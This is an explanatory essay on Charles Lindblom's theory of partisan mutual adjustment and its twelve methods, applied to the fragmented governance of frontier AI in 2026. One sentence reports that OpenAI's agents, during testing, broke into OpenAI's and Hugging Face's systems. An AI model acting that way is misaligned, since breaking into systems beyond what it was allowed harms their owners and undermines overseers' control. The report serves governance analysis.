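# Partisan mutual adjustment and the governance of frontier AI

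## What partisan mutual adjustment is, and who decides about frontier AI

Partisan mutual adjustment is coordination among decision-makers who have different aims and no central authority over them. Each adapts to the others or tries to influence them, which may produce a workable pattern that nobody designed. Charles Lindblom (1917–2018), an American economist and political scientist who taught at Yale, named the idea. He developed it in the early 1960s with the United States government in mind and devoted a 1965 book to it, *The Intelligence of Democracy*. The idea is relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models, because companies, testing bodies, agencies, states and countries all make decisions about those models and none of them is in charge of the rest.

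Lindblom was arguing against a view of good policy that most economists thought too obvious to need defending. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, summarised it as seven principles: survey every factor that bears on the decision, define society's objectives clearly, treat policies as means to those ends, choose deliberately and explicitly, calculate costs and minimise them, rely on reason and cooperation instead of coercion and conflict, and put decisions that depend heavily on one another through a single process. Congress did badly by that standard. One set of committees authorised programmes and another voted the money, no formal process matched revenue to spending, and Congress enacted separate appropriations bills but never the budget as a whole. Lindblom did not dispute these facts, but he objected that the critics had taken their principles from the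 way a person solves a small problem and had never shown that a government would do better by following them. He thought a full survey of a large problem was more than any mind or committee could manage.

Lindblom opposed what can be called central coordination, in which one person, or one closely cooperating group, surveys the whole problem and directs the others.

### What counts as coordination

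Lindblom's 1965 book defines coordination by its results, so decisions can be coordinated without a coordinator. Decisions form a coordinated set if adjustments among them avoid, reduce, counterbalance or outweigh the adverse consequences that any one of them has for the others, at least to a degree and some of the time. Suppose a city's water department wants to dig up a street that the roads department is about to resurface. The water department can avoid the damage by digging first, reduce it by digging up only one lane, or counterbalance it by paying for repairs. The benefit may also outweigh the damage, if the new water main is worth more to the city than the road surface it ruins.

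This definition does not specify who makes the adjustments. *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks* (Scharpf and Mohr 1994) quotes Lindblom's claim that people can coordinate without a coordinator, a dominant common purpose, or rules that fully prescribe their relations to each other. *Resisting Comprehensive Action*, a text from the American education-policy group Education Evolving, gives an everyday example. People walking fast towards each other on a busy sidewalk pass without injury, although no one directs them, they are going to different places, and any custom of keeping to one side does not settle where each person steps.

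A partisan, in Lindblom's sense, is a decision-maker who pursues its own aims and does not assume that others share them. The term does not refer to political parties or imply selfishness. An agency that cares only about wildlife, for example, is a partisan for wildlife. Partisans may cooperate or recognize a shared problem, but partisan mutual adjustment does not require them to.

Lindblom's readers disagree about how demanding the definition is. Scharpf and Mohr take the word "outweighed" to imply the economist Nicholas Kaldor's test, on which a measure is worth taking whenever its total benefits exceed its total harms. That is laxer than the Pareto test, which rules out any change that leaves somebody worse off. Greenwood (2015), in *Governance, Coordination, and Evaluation*, reads Lindblom as denying that benefits and harms can always be totalled, since the ends at stake often have no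 common unit and equality also matters. Greenwood's reading fits the 1961 paper better, because Lindblom says there that society has no agreed formula for weighting conflicting values. The Kaldor test does have a practical advantage, since it can be used in a computer model.

Greenwood also stresses that coordination differs from consistency. Two agencies can give safety different weights and still be well coordinated, and those differences may reflect a society whose members disagree about safety more faithfully than consistency would. The planning scholar Ernest Alexander objected that a definition this inclusive is close to meaningless. Greenwood replies that Lindblom left it open on purpose, so that one could compare very different institutions by what they achieve. That seems right, but people with different values can then disagree about whether the same set of decisions is coordinated,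 and the definition gives them no way to resolve the disagreement.

### The highway example

Lindblom illustrated the process in 1961 with a hypothetical road-building programme. The President and some of his advisers agree to spend far more on highways to strengthen national defence, reduce congestion and promote economic development. Their plan is a poor survey of the relevant values because it leaves out how evenly federal money is spread across the states, road deaths, the profits of existing toll roads, the homes and recreation areas in the way, and even church attendance.

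Other people then take up what the planners ignored. When the programme reaches Congress, if not before, representatives of the states or the toll-road authorities speak up, and they may agree with the planners on changes without either side adopting the other's values. Some interests wait until Congress is considering the programme, and others try to influence the officials who will carry it out. Years later, churchmen notice that too many people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to get them back, perhaps without knowing that the highway programme contributed to the problem.

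So the decisions taken together can be rational even if each decision-maker neglects important values, as long as somebody attends to those values at some point. Lindblom did not require that every value get equal weight, and noted that central coordination does not weight them equally either. He offered the example only to show that this is possible, and it is not evidence of how often it happens.

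He allows that a neglected value may move nobody to act for a decade, but he passes over the difficulty this creates. The delay is tolerable for the churches, since a congregation that has drifted away can come back, but not for the people who die on the new roads in the meantime. How well the process works must therefore depend on whether somebody notices the harm while it can still be repaired, which will matter a good deal for AI.

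### Neighbouring ideas

Lindblom is better known for incrementalism, or "muddling through", which means making policy in small steps away from what already exists, comparing only a few options, and expecting to choose again soon. Incrementalism and partisan mutual adjustment support each other. A decision-maker who simplifies a problem by ignoring most of the values in it becomes a partisan for the values that remain, and has to hope that others will look after the rest. But incrementalism describes how one decision-maker chooses, and Lindblom lists it among the methods that a central coordinator could use. Partisans can also take very large steps. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

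Partisan mutual adjustment more closely resembles a market. In a purely competitive market, each firm responds to current conditions without considering how its choices affect others, and adjusts again when conditions change. These adjustments allocate resources as a by-product. Lindblom modelled one kind of partisan mutual adjustment on this, but his partisans can also defer to one another, argue, threaten, bargain and form alliances (he eventually distinguished twelve methods), mostly without prices to guide them. Greenwood compares him with Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that prices carry knowledge no planner could collect. Hayek doubted that politics could do anything similar, but Lindblom thought it could, and he paid more attention than Hayek did to the inequalities that markets produce and the harm they do to outsiders.

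Lindblom took part of the idea from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. Polanyi's *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) begins with people whose separate efforts simply add up, such as women shelling peas or a chess team whose score is the sum of its members' wins. Scientists, by contrast, could make no progress by working in isolation. As Lindblom describes the general method, several decision-makers want to solve a problem that they all recognise but no central authority can solve. Each keeps adjusting to the positions the others have taken until nobody needs to move again. Lindblom dropped the requirement of a shared problem. The churchmen and the highway planners are working on different problems, yet their decisions end up adjusted to each other.

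Delegation within a hierarchy can look like partisan mutual adjustment from outside, because many people make decisions in both. But in delegation, someone at the top has divided up the problem and remains responsible for putting the parts back together. According to Education Evolving's text, even "decentralization" implies a centre from which someone has handed down power. The distinction is less clear in practice. Lindblom observed that subordinates often misreport facts to their superiors and that subdivisions develop their own goals, so a good deal of partisan adjustment happens inside organisations that are formally hierarchical.

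Voting, finally, turns many preferences into one decision that binds everyone, whereas mutual adjustment leaves many decisions in place, made by different people. Lindblom did not think elections could supply a government with agreed objectives. Voters don't necessarily share their chosen candidate's view on every issue, and most budget choices never come up in a campaign. People do not even agree on how far a bare majority should prevail over a minority that cares much more. For example, the United States let only certain categories of farmers vote on some farm policies. Votes still have a place in mutual adjustment because they are among the things a legislator can offer or withhold.

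### Who decides about frontier AI in late 2026

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them. They find that different parties hold these and that no structure connects them.

Frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Within the law, each decides for itself what to train, how much testing to do, when to release a model and whether to hold one back. Each can therefore slow its own work, but as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, none can slow the others.

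Evaluators are bodies outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. They can inspect, warn and publish, but they cannot stop a release, and how much they see depends largely on what the developer will show them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. These are substantial promises, but a company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it unless a contract or a law prevents it.

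The US federal government has more power than it has chosen to use. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, nevertheless sees it as licensing, and points out that the administration had not published the framework by mid-October, which left it unclear which models were covered. Both descriptions could be true, since a company may find a White House request hard to refuse even when no statute backs it. The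 administration says it prefers cooperation. When it announced a further order and an accord with the industry on 29 September, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

US states can pass laws governing companies that do business within them. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Congress can override state laws like this one by passing a federal law, which is called preemption.

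The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers of general-purpose models and lets the European Commission fine them and, as a last resort, order a model off the European market. In China, government rules dating from 2023 require many providers of public generative AI services to pass a security assessment and file details with the authorities.

International bodies have the least power. The UN General Assembly has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which can publish warnings and set out options, but governments and companies can ignore them. Its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during testing, broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. The panel warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

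Governments can influence AI developers outside their borders. The EU's rules reach American companies that want European customers, and Washington can restrict exports of the advanced chips that foreign developers need. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the limits when they say that governments can regulate only within their borders. But partisans have this kind of influence too, and it falls well short of command. The US federal government is the closest candidate for a central coordinator, because so many of the leading developers are American. Congress could make the pre-release review compulsory and preempt the states. The federal government would then be a central coordinator within the US, but it would remain one partisan among several internationally because it couldn't give orders to Beijing or Brussels.

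The developers, at least, may now have a purpose in common, but it is not yet a dominant one, because they are also competing for customers and capital. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but left the details open. In this they are closer to Polanyi's scientists, who recognise a problem together, than to Lindblom's churchmen and highway planners. But Amodei thinks that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far the democracies can slow down, and he considers the higher forms of global agreement unlikely.

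## Lindblom's twelve methods of adjustment

Lindblom's 1961 paper lists three types of adjustment between partisans, and his book *The Intelligence of Democracy* lists twelve methods in two families.

### The three types of 1961

Lindblom modelled atomistic adjustment on the competitive market. The decision-maker ignores how its decision affects other groups, whether or not it knows of these effects, and so does not try to manipulate those groups. The highway planners in his example acted atomistically towards the churches they overlooked.

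In deferential adjustment, the decision-maker avoids any policy that would constrain or harm another group and pursues its aims in the space the others leave open. Some members of Congress, for example, drop a proposal when it conflicts with the President's programme. The President also leaves alone some questions that are formally open to him because a coalition in Congress cares about them.

In strategic adjustment, decision-makers manipulate one another. They may argue, exchange threats and promises, or directly injure and obstruct each other. A group with no leverage over its opponent can also work through an ally, for instance by getting the President to dismiss the head of an agency that is obstructing it.

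One body often uses all three types at once. A highway agency might ignore the churches, avoid a national park and bargain with a toll-road authority in the same month.

### Two families

*Kako shvatiti inkrementalizam?* (Petković 2007) explains that Lindblom's 1965 book divides adjustment into a passive and an active form, and these into twelve methods, with examples from practice. The passive form is adaptive adjustment, in which one decision-maker (X) fits its decision to another (Y) without seeking a response. Its three methods are parametric, deferential and calculated adjustment. The active form is manipulated adjustment, in which X tries to induce a response from Y. Its nine methods are negotiation, bargaining, partisan discussion, compensation, reciprocity, authoritative prescription, unconditional manipulation, prior decision and indirect manipulation.

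Deferential adjustment is one of the adaptive methods, although a common shorthand contrasts "adaptive" with "deferential" adjustment. Its opposite among the adaptive methods is parametric adjustment, the 1965 name for roughly what Lindblom had called atomistic adjustment. His earlier strategic type became the whole family of manipulated methods in 1965, and calculated adjustment was new.

### The adaptive methods

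In parametric adjustment, X adjusts its decision to what Y has already decided and is expected to decide. X does not try to induce a response from Y as a recognised condition of making its own decision effective, and it ignores the consequences for Y. The name fits because a parameter in mathematics is a quantity held fixed while working out something else.

X can take account of Y's expected decisions while ignoring its own effect on Y. For example, a commuter who leaves home early to miss the rush hour predicts what other drivers will do, but doesn't suppose that her one car will change when they set out. According to Scharpf and Mohr, X needs to know only the present situation, its own possible moves, and what each move would achieve if everything else stayed the same. It need not know what Y wants or guess how Y will react. Lindblom gave an everyday example in a 1983 talk in Minnesota,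 notes of which Kolderie (1983) published in *Two Different Ways of Doing Something*. He said that if a fire alarm rang and everybody had thirty seconds to get out, people would each make for the nearest door without stopping to elect a chairman.

In deferential adjustment, X also does not try to induce a response, but it either deliberately avoids harming Y's values or takes care not to harm them knowingly. Lindblom excluded trivial harms and judged harm by Y's values as Y sees them when X makes its decision. X can therefore defer to Y and still do damage that neither of them foresaw, or that Y minds only later. X does not shape its decision to create a gain for Y, which distinguishes deference from generosity.

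German ministries worked this way when Scharpf and his colleague Renate Mayntz studied them in the 1970s. The Cabinet was generally unwilling to act while departments still disagreed, so each department designed its proposals to avoid objections from the others. Scharpf calls this negative coordination.

Scharpf and Mohr call calculated adjustment a mixed form, less interesting in theory than the other two, and don't discuss it further. Presumably they mean that X weighs harm to Y against the gain, and will impose the harm if the gain is large enough. A council adjusts this way when it closes a shopping street for a festival but picks a Sunday because the shopkeepers will lose less trade. The method deserves more attention than it gets, because public bodies can seldom ignore everyone they affect or avoid hurting anyone.

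### The manipulated methods

Lindblom's nine manipulated methods differ mainly in what X uses to influence Y. Several examples below come from *Coordination Without Hierarchy* (Chisholm 1992), a study of public transport in the San Francisco Bay Area between 1978 and 1980. Six agencies ran most of the buses and trains there, and they shared streets, stations and passengers.

**Negotiation** seems to be the general case. Two parties each seek a response from the other and try to reach an agreement. When the Golden Gate transit district rented short buses from AC Transit, across the bay, for weekend trips up Mount Tamalpais, the two had to settle when and how to collect and return the buses, how to pay for them, and how to handle emptying the fareboxes.

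**Partisan discussion** is persuasion between people who have not agreed on their aims. A senator who wants lower taxes may point a colleague who favours high spending to facts that support a tax cut, or argue that the cut would serve something the colleague already wants. Lindblom distinguished this from cooperative discussion, in which people who share an objective work out how to reach it.

**Bargaining** is the exchange of threats and promises. Lindblom's 1961 example is the Pick-Sloan plan for the Missouri River, which came out of an exchange of promises between two federal agencies, the Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau.

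In **compensation**, X makes up for a loss that its decision would cause Y. For example, a road authority that wants to build a road through a farm may offer to build the farmer an underpass. Because the offer is a promise, one can also treat compensation as a special form of bargaining.

**Reciprocity** is the return of favours. BART, the regional rail system, had mutual-assistance agreements with both AC Transit and Muni, San Francisco's city transit system. If one partner's service broke down temporarily, the other filled in and could claim help in return later.

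In **authoritative prescription**, X tells Y what to do, and Y complies because it accepts X's authority. A fire marshal uses it to make a theatre unlock an exit. Scharpf and Mohr describe it as direct hierarchical control.

They describe **unconditional manipulation** as the indirect form of hierarchical control. The word "unconditional" suggests that X changes Y's circumstances outright instead of saying what will happen if Y does this or that. A city that builds speed bumps, for example, slows drivers down without giving them a new order. But the tie to hierarchy looks too narrow. In 1961 Lindblom had already described groups that injure, forestall or cripple one another without communicating, so that the victim may not know who was responsible. An agency with no authority over a rival can do this by hiring away the rival's engineers to stall its project.

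**Prior decision** means acting first, so that Y has to respond to an accomplished fact. Someone who books a restaurant while her friends are still debating where to eat has made a prior decision. Scharpf and Mohr cite Philipp Genschel's research on international telecommunications standards committees, whose fields overlap. Whichever committee is further ahead defines its own standard, and the others take it into account. The others are making a parametric adjustment, but the leader has made a prior decision only if it moved early in order to bind them.

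**Indirect manipulation** works through a third party that has influence over Y. In 1958 Muni was worried about traffic congestion but could not give orders to neighbouring transit operators. The city could, so Muni had San Francisco's Police Code amended to put certain areas of the city off limits to every other transit operator.

### Sorting a decision

A reader can match most decisions to one of the twelve methods by answering three questions. Each question is about a single decision by X, because X and Y may be using different methods on each other.

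1. Does X seek a response from Y in order to make its own decision effective? If it does not, the method is adaptive and question 2 settles which one. If it does, the method is manipulated, and question 3 applies.
2. Does X weigh the effect on Y? If X gives it no weight, the adjustment is parametric. If X rules out anything that it knows would do Y more than trivial harm, the adjustment is deferential. If X treats the harm as one cost among several, it is calculated.
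3. What does X use to get the response? It may use argument (partisan discussion), threats and promises (bargaining), payment for a loss (compensation), a favour given or owed (reciprocity), a recognised right to command (authoritative prescription), a change in Y's circumstances with no condition attached (unconditional manipulation), an accomplished fact (prior decision) or somebody else's influence (indirect manipulation). Negotiation is the broader label for talks that combine several of these.

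An adjustment sometimes involves more than one method. The Metropolitan Transportation Commission, which planned for the whole Bay Area and passed on federal and state grants, refused to release certain funds to Muni until Muni set up a planning unit. Muni had no interest in one but reluctantly complied. The commission was enforcing federal and state guidelines, which are prescriptions, but it did so by withholding money on a condition, which is bargaining. The condition probably mattered more than the guidelines, since Muni gave in only when the money was at stake.

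A harder problem is that the first question depends on X's aims, which outsiders may not know. In the late 1970s the Southern Pacific railroad wanted to end its commuter trains south of San Francisco because they were increasingly unprofitable. Three of the public operators stood to lose connecting passengers. The railroad could have made the same announcement whether or not it was seeking a response. The decision was parametric if the railroad looked only at its own accounts, but the announcement was a bargaining move if it also hoped that the prospect of closure would bring in a public subsidy.

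### Commands, silent threats and fear

Lindblom could include commands in a system that is supposed to have no centre because he took a modest view of authority. Petković reports that he treated it as a routine permission to control, under which superiors give orders and subordinates obey, whether or not they think the orders are justified. According to Kolderie, Lindblom also said in the Minnesota talk that people have to rebuild authority from one situation to the next by securing consent. Petković thinks it is a mistake to define authority as permission to control, because any stable authority needs at least a little legitimacy, which may come from habit, interest, emotional attachment or rational justification.

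The two can agree for sorting purposes, since both make X's power to command depend on something in Y. The theatre owner obeys the fire marshal but can later appeal or lobby the council to change the fire code. The marshal also commands only some people on some matters, so such orders fall well short of central coordination.

An unspoken threat is harder to classify. Muni vigorously resisted letting Samtrans, the bus operator from the county to the south, carry local passengers inside San Francisco. Suppose Muni had instead kept quiet and left Samtrans to guess how it would react. If Muni had meant Samtrans to take a hint, for example by stationing spare buses along the disputed route, it would have been using a conditional threat to get a response, which is bargaining. This only slightly stretches Lindblom's 1961 account, in which bargainers communicate, because people can communicate through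 their actions. If Muni had no such purpose, it would have made no threat, however nervous Samtrans felt, and only Samtrans would have been adjusting.

Samtrans would then be deferring only if deference can come from fear. Lindblom wrote in 1961 that citizens and policy-makers both defer to avoid adverse countermoves, and the 1965 definition does not mention motive. Scharpf also lists the anticipation of retaliation among the conditions that sustain negative coordination, along with legal rights, vetoes and mutual sympathy. Samtrans would still pass the first question, even though it fears Muni's response, because it would be choosing a course that gave Muni nothing to respond to, not trying to get Muni to do something. If it offered to stay out of local service in return for more space at the downtown bus stops, it would be bargaining.

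Lindblom's later work on business has the same structure. Governments depend on private investment for growth and jobs, so officials respect investors' interests even when no one lobbies for them. Scharpf and Mohr describe this as deference. An investor who moves a factory abroad for a better return may be acting parametrically, with no wish to influence anyone, while officials who try not to provoke such a move are deferring. Neither has threatened the other, yet investors gain a great deal of power. A pattern of deference is therefore poor evidence that the parties respect each other or have similar strength.

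### Regrouping the negotiations

Scharpf and Mohr find the definitions of negotiation in the manipulated half of the list neither original nor systematic, and they call the remaining methods in that half "extremely heterogeneous". The criticism is fair. Compensation and reciprocity describe what X offers, prior decision describes when X moves, and indirect manipulation describes how X reaches Y, so a single act can be all four at once.

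Scharpf and Mohr also think that some entries do not belong together. They remark that Lindblom would have written a different book if he had believed hierarchical control to be generally efficient. They see prior decision as a less short-sighted version of parametric adjustment, whose value depends on the situation. When two friends want to dine together but prefer different restaurants, there is more than one Nash equilibrium (a set of choices that neither would change alone), and whoever books first gets her choice. In a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player who shows her coin first is certain to lose. Scharpf and Mohr add that moving first makes no difference when a game has exactly one equilibrium in which neither player randomises. This claim is too strong, because textbook models of two competing firms have a single equilibrium when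 the firms choose output at the same time, yet a firm that commits to a large output first can still gain.

Scharpf and Mohr classify the methods that aim at voluntary agreement differently, by how much the parties need to find or create something of value and how much they disagree about dividing it. All negotiations involve both to some degree, but not with equal urgency.

| | Division matters little | Division matters a great deal |
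|---|---|---|
| **Creating value matters little** | Negative coordination | Bargaining |
| **Creating value matters a great deal** | Problem solving | Positive coordination |

Negative coordination needs little discussion. A shopper faces a fixed price and buys or walks away, and a ministry with a veto allows or blocks another ministry's proposal. Because a refusal ends the matter, nobody gains by bluffing. In bargaining, the thing at stake already exists and the parties dispute the terms, as in the sale of a house or a disagreement over wages. A payment can make a proposal acceptable to a side it would otherwise leave worse off, but both sides have reason to misstate what the deal is worth to them.

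Problem solving is possible when the parties can set aside the question of who gets what. They may have settled it beforehand, as companies do in a joint venture contract, or as Swiss parties do by dividing the federal ministries among themselves in fixed proportions. Or they may not yet know who will benefit. Scharpf and Mohr mention a group of competing firms that managed to collaborate on research only once it was clear that they were all very far from having a product to sell. Lindblom called this mode cooperative discussion and thought it marginal at best, but Scharpf and Mohr's examples suggest that he underrated it.

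In positive coordination, the parties have to invent a solution and divide the gains at the same time. Mayntz and Scharpf saw this in German interdepartmental task forces, whose members were supposed to devise policies that cut across several ministries while protecting the interests of their own. These tasks conflict because people need to share information freely to find better solutions, but a negotiator who wants a large share benefits from hiding how much she wants the deal. Anyone who is candid can be exploited by others who are not, so the parties need to trust each other and agree on what a fair division would be.

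The table and Lindblom's list define some of the same terms differently. Lindblom identifies bargaining by its instruments, threats and promises, while Scharpf and Mohr identify it by its subject, the division of a gain or loss. Scharpf and Mohr's "negative coordination" also covers two practices that Lindblom would separate. In the first, X avoids harming Y without asking, so X has to judge what Y would mind. In the second, X has to ask Y, who holds a veto. Y then makes that judgement, so a mistake by X about Y's interests does much less damage.

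The table also has no clear place for threats. Scharpf and Mohr assume that people voluntarily enter an agreement only if they expect to do better than they would without it, but an agreement made under threat can meet that condition. A shopkeeper who pays a gang to leave his windows alone does better than he would by refusing, but worse than if the gang had never approached him. To distinguish his case from an ordinary purchase, one has to compare the deal with what would have happened if the other side had left him alone.

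## Lindblom's argument against central coordination

Lindblom thought partisan mutual adjustment often produced good results, and he made two claims about it that people tend to confuse. The first is that it is feasible for problems too large for anyone to plan. The second is that it produces better policy than central coordination would. To support the first, he needed only to show what planners cannot do. The second also requires some reason to expect partisans to do well, since they can adjust to one another in a dozen ways and still get poor results.

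Lindblom belonged to the pluralist tradition in political science, whose members saw politics as competition among many groups. Pluralists usually asked whether this competition stops anyone from gaining too much power, whereas he asked whether it helps a society choose rationally.

### The limits of one mind

People can survey a complex problem only in part, because they can grasp, calculate and remember only so much and lack much of the information they need. Lindblom noted that people choose a spouse or an occupation after considering only a few of the things that matter, and he said he would not be so foolish as to attempt more himself. When he wrote, the federal budget ran to 2,000 pages and the committee hearings on it to many thousands more. He suspected that pressing Congress to survey it all would make its decisions worse.

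Lindblom agreed that dividing the work among people pushes the limits back, but he argued that some parts of a problem depend on each other so closely that whoever is in charge still has to deal with them. The best way to divide the work also changes with conditions. He quoted Charles Hitch of the RAND research institute, who said that the difficulties of operations research (the mathematical analysis of decisions) grow about tenfold with each higher level of decision. A model can include most of the factors that affect traffic on one bridge, but almost none of those that matter in a major foreign-policy decision.

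Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, finds that the evidence for Lindblom's premise that people have cognitive limits has grown stronger since 1959. Better computers could ease those limits further, but a planner with unlimited computing power would still have to decide whose values to plan for.

### Values without a formula

Suppose Congress is deciding how much to spend on inspecting income tax returns. Some members want the extra revenue, some want to weaken the income tax, and some support the tax but dislike officials prying into private affairs. They may well agree on a sum, but nobody can then say whether Congress achieved its objective at the lowest cost, because its members never shared an objective. Lindblom thought most large public decisions are like this. People can agree on a policy they want for different reasons, and making them agree on objectives first would only add to their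 disagreements.

The economist Abram Bergson, commenting on the 1961 paper, doubted that officials could easily avoid general principles. Even a small programme changes what households can buy, so an official has to decide whether to value those goods at market prices and how much it matters who gets them. These decisions involve about as many commitments as economic theory requires. Bergson is right about the individual official, but Lindblom can accept this because he expected each partisan to weigh costs carefully by its own values. He denied only that the government as a whole has a set of values for weighing them.

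Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, raises a harder problem. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent collective ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. The rule must work for any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and not let one person dictate the result. Majority voting breaks down by going round in circles. Imagine three legislators with these rankings:

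| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legislator 1** | Highways | Schools | Tax cuts |
| **Legislator 2** | Schools | Tax cuts | Highways |
| **Legislator 3** | Tax cuts | Highways | Schools |

Suppose highways beat schools by two votes to one, schools beat tax cuts, and tax cuts beat highways. The winner then depends on when the voting stops. If mutual adjustment works the same way, it is hard to see why the outcome it stops at would be intelligent.

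Lindblom rejected the test of whether "social" preferences are consistently ordered, because he thought no such set of preferences exists and partisans revise their aims as they go along. Arrow's theorem also applies to a planner who tries to combine everybody's preferences into one ranking. She can escape the impossibility by imposing her own ranking.

Miller (1983), in *Pluralism and Social Choice*, noticed that pluralists credit essentially the same patterns of preference with making a democracy stable that social choice theorists blame for making its decisions unstable. Both views can be right, because if every winning option can lose later, today's losers have a reason to keep taking part. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, reports that pluralists later argued that such cycles are good for democracy. That is a reasonable defence of the system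 as a whole, but it doesn't show that any particular decision is wise, and it offers little to people on the losing side of an irreversible decision.

### The six hypotheses of 1961

So far the argument shows that planning is harder than it looks. Lindblom saw that partisans' decisions might interlock and still form no desirable pattern, and he offered six hypotheses in response:

1. Any group can make a value that it thinks important influence policy somewhere.
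2. Mutual adjustment often gives conflicting values satisfactory weights.
3. In particular, its weighting meets the requirements of consent.
4. It makes citizens clearer about their own preferences and gives leaders a better knowledge of them.
5. It often dissolves conflicts that come from narrow or hasty views of a group's interests.
6. Whether it is more coercive than central coordination depends on the rules of the game.

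He gave reasons for these but no systematic evidence. He thought the first three were enough to cast doubt on the view that central coordination is generally superior and to justify research into when each method works better.

### Who speaks up, and when

The first hypothesis holds only if neglected values find a defender somewhere, as the toll-road authorities did in the highway example. Lindblom had made a bolder claim in 1959. According to Pal's *Assessing incrementalism*, he argued then that every important value or interest has a watchdog. Bergson suspected that an official who ignored something important and trusted others to deal with it would often be disappointed.

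The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action*, published in the same year as Lindblom's book. Suppose a tariff costs each of 100 million households $6 a year and earns each of ten firms $50 million. The households lose $600 million in total, and the firms gain only $500 million. But a household that joins a campaign against the tariff can save at most $6, and it would save the same $6 if others did the campaigning. The firms therefore organise and the households mostly do not. On Olson's reasoning, the most widely shared interests are the hardest to organise. Lindblom, however, had based his support for his second hypothesis on the assumption that policy responds more to values that many people share or hold intensely.

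Lindblom's partial answer was that a small active minority can stand in for everyone else if its values roughly match those of the wider public who care about the issue. In a 2000 interview in Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he compared such people to the roughly 5 per cent of shoppers who watch prices and so keep them down for everybody, though he added that he might be far too optimistic about politics. The comparison is weak because careful shoppers want the same low prices as careless ones, whereas Olson's argument gives a reason to expect that the active minority in politics will want something different from everyone else.

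Lindblom also thought that governments should strengthen groups whose interests get too little protection, such as those that speak for animals and the natural environment in negotiations over livestock farming. The American Interest's *Populist Illusions and Pluralist Realities* (2014) similarly argues that intense and concentrated preferences may now count for too much, but that the remedy is to make representation by groups fairer, since suppressing it would fail. Such reforms would help, but officials would have to work out which interests were missing, and that is a smaller version of the survey that Lindblom thought nobody could complete.

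Some of the people affected cannot organise. Gerhard Colm, who also commented on the 1961 paper, asked how unborn generations could express their preferences about programmes that will affect them. Living partisans can represent them, but future people cannot replace a representative who does it badly.

Even a willing defender may act too late to undo a harm. Lindblom's early work assumed that later decisions can repair earlier ones. Pal thinks this assumption has been undermined by research on path dependence, the way early choices can close off later ones. Scharpf and Mohr give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which they consider an inferior design that people got stuck with because they could not reach a better one step by step. Lindblom could fairly reply that planners overlook harms too, but a planner who knows she may have missed something can delay an irreversible step until somebody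 has checked it. Among partisans, that delay happens only if someone both wants to impose it and has the power to do so.

### What each partisan needs to know

A partisan needs to know only its own part of the problem if others will defend the values it neglects, so nobody has to gather all the facts in one place. In his 1965 book, Lindblom hoped that partisans who kept responding to one another's latest moves would gradually approach a settled outcome.

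Scharpf and Mohr doubt that this will usually happen when partisans only adjust parametrically. The chance that partisans settle on any outcome falls rapidly as the number of partisans and options grows, and they may keep adjusting indefinitely. A settled outcome can also be bad. When many unions compete, each pushes for higher wages, prices rise, and all their members can end up worse off, although no union would gain by holding back alone.

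Partisans can try to escape by deferring to one another or bargaining, and Scharpf and Mohr's computer simulations suggest that some combinations of methods do much better than any one alone. But partisans then need to know more about one another, which reduces the advantage mutual adjustment has over central coordination in requiring less knowledge. For example, a union that wants to bargain for general restraint has to find out what the other unions would accept and whether they will keep their word.

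### Conflict and vetoes

Lindblom valued conflict as a method of coordination, within limits that he left for others to explore. Opponents of a proposal have a motive to look for mistakes that its supporters would rather not find. He even suggested that governments should sometimes give closely connected problems to separate agencies, so that the agencies would have to adjust to each other to handle the connections.

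Lindblom's fourth and fifth hypotheses describe other effects conflict can have. Leaders who compete for followers try to outdo one another in spelling out what the group wants and how to get it. A leader looking for allies has to define the group's interest in a way those allies can accept. Sometimes the result is what Mary Parker Follett, an early writer on management, called integration, in which both sides get what they want. In her example, one reader in a library wanted a window open and another wanted it shut, so they opened a window in the next room.

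Often the parties have no other forum to turn to, and a conflict among people who hold vetoes can then block all action. Lindblom hoped that vetoes would push people to look for solutions everyone could accept. Scharpf and Mohr calculate the odds for a simple case in which the options are scattered at random and the parties' preferences are unrelated. A proposal that attracts one party then has a one-in-two chance of being acceptable to a second. With *n* parties, the chance that all the others accept is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so with eleven it is below one in a thousand. Real negotiators do better because they design proposals to suit one another and compensate those who would lose, but each additional veto still narrows the range of possible agreements.

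Vetoes are most dangerous when the present situation is getting worse. If fish are disappearing from a lake, one boat owner who prefers the old quota can block a lower one, and the stock keeps falling. In *Lindblom's lament*, Atkinson attributes much of the failure to make timely and innovative policy to this pull of the status quo.

### Weights and consent

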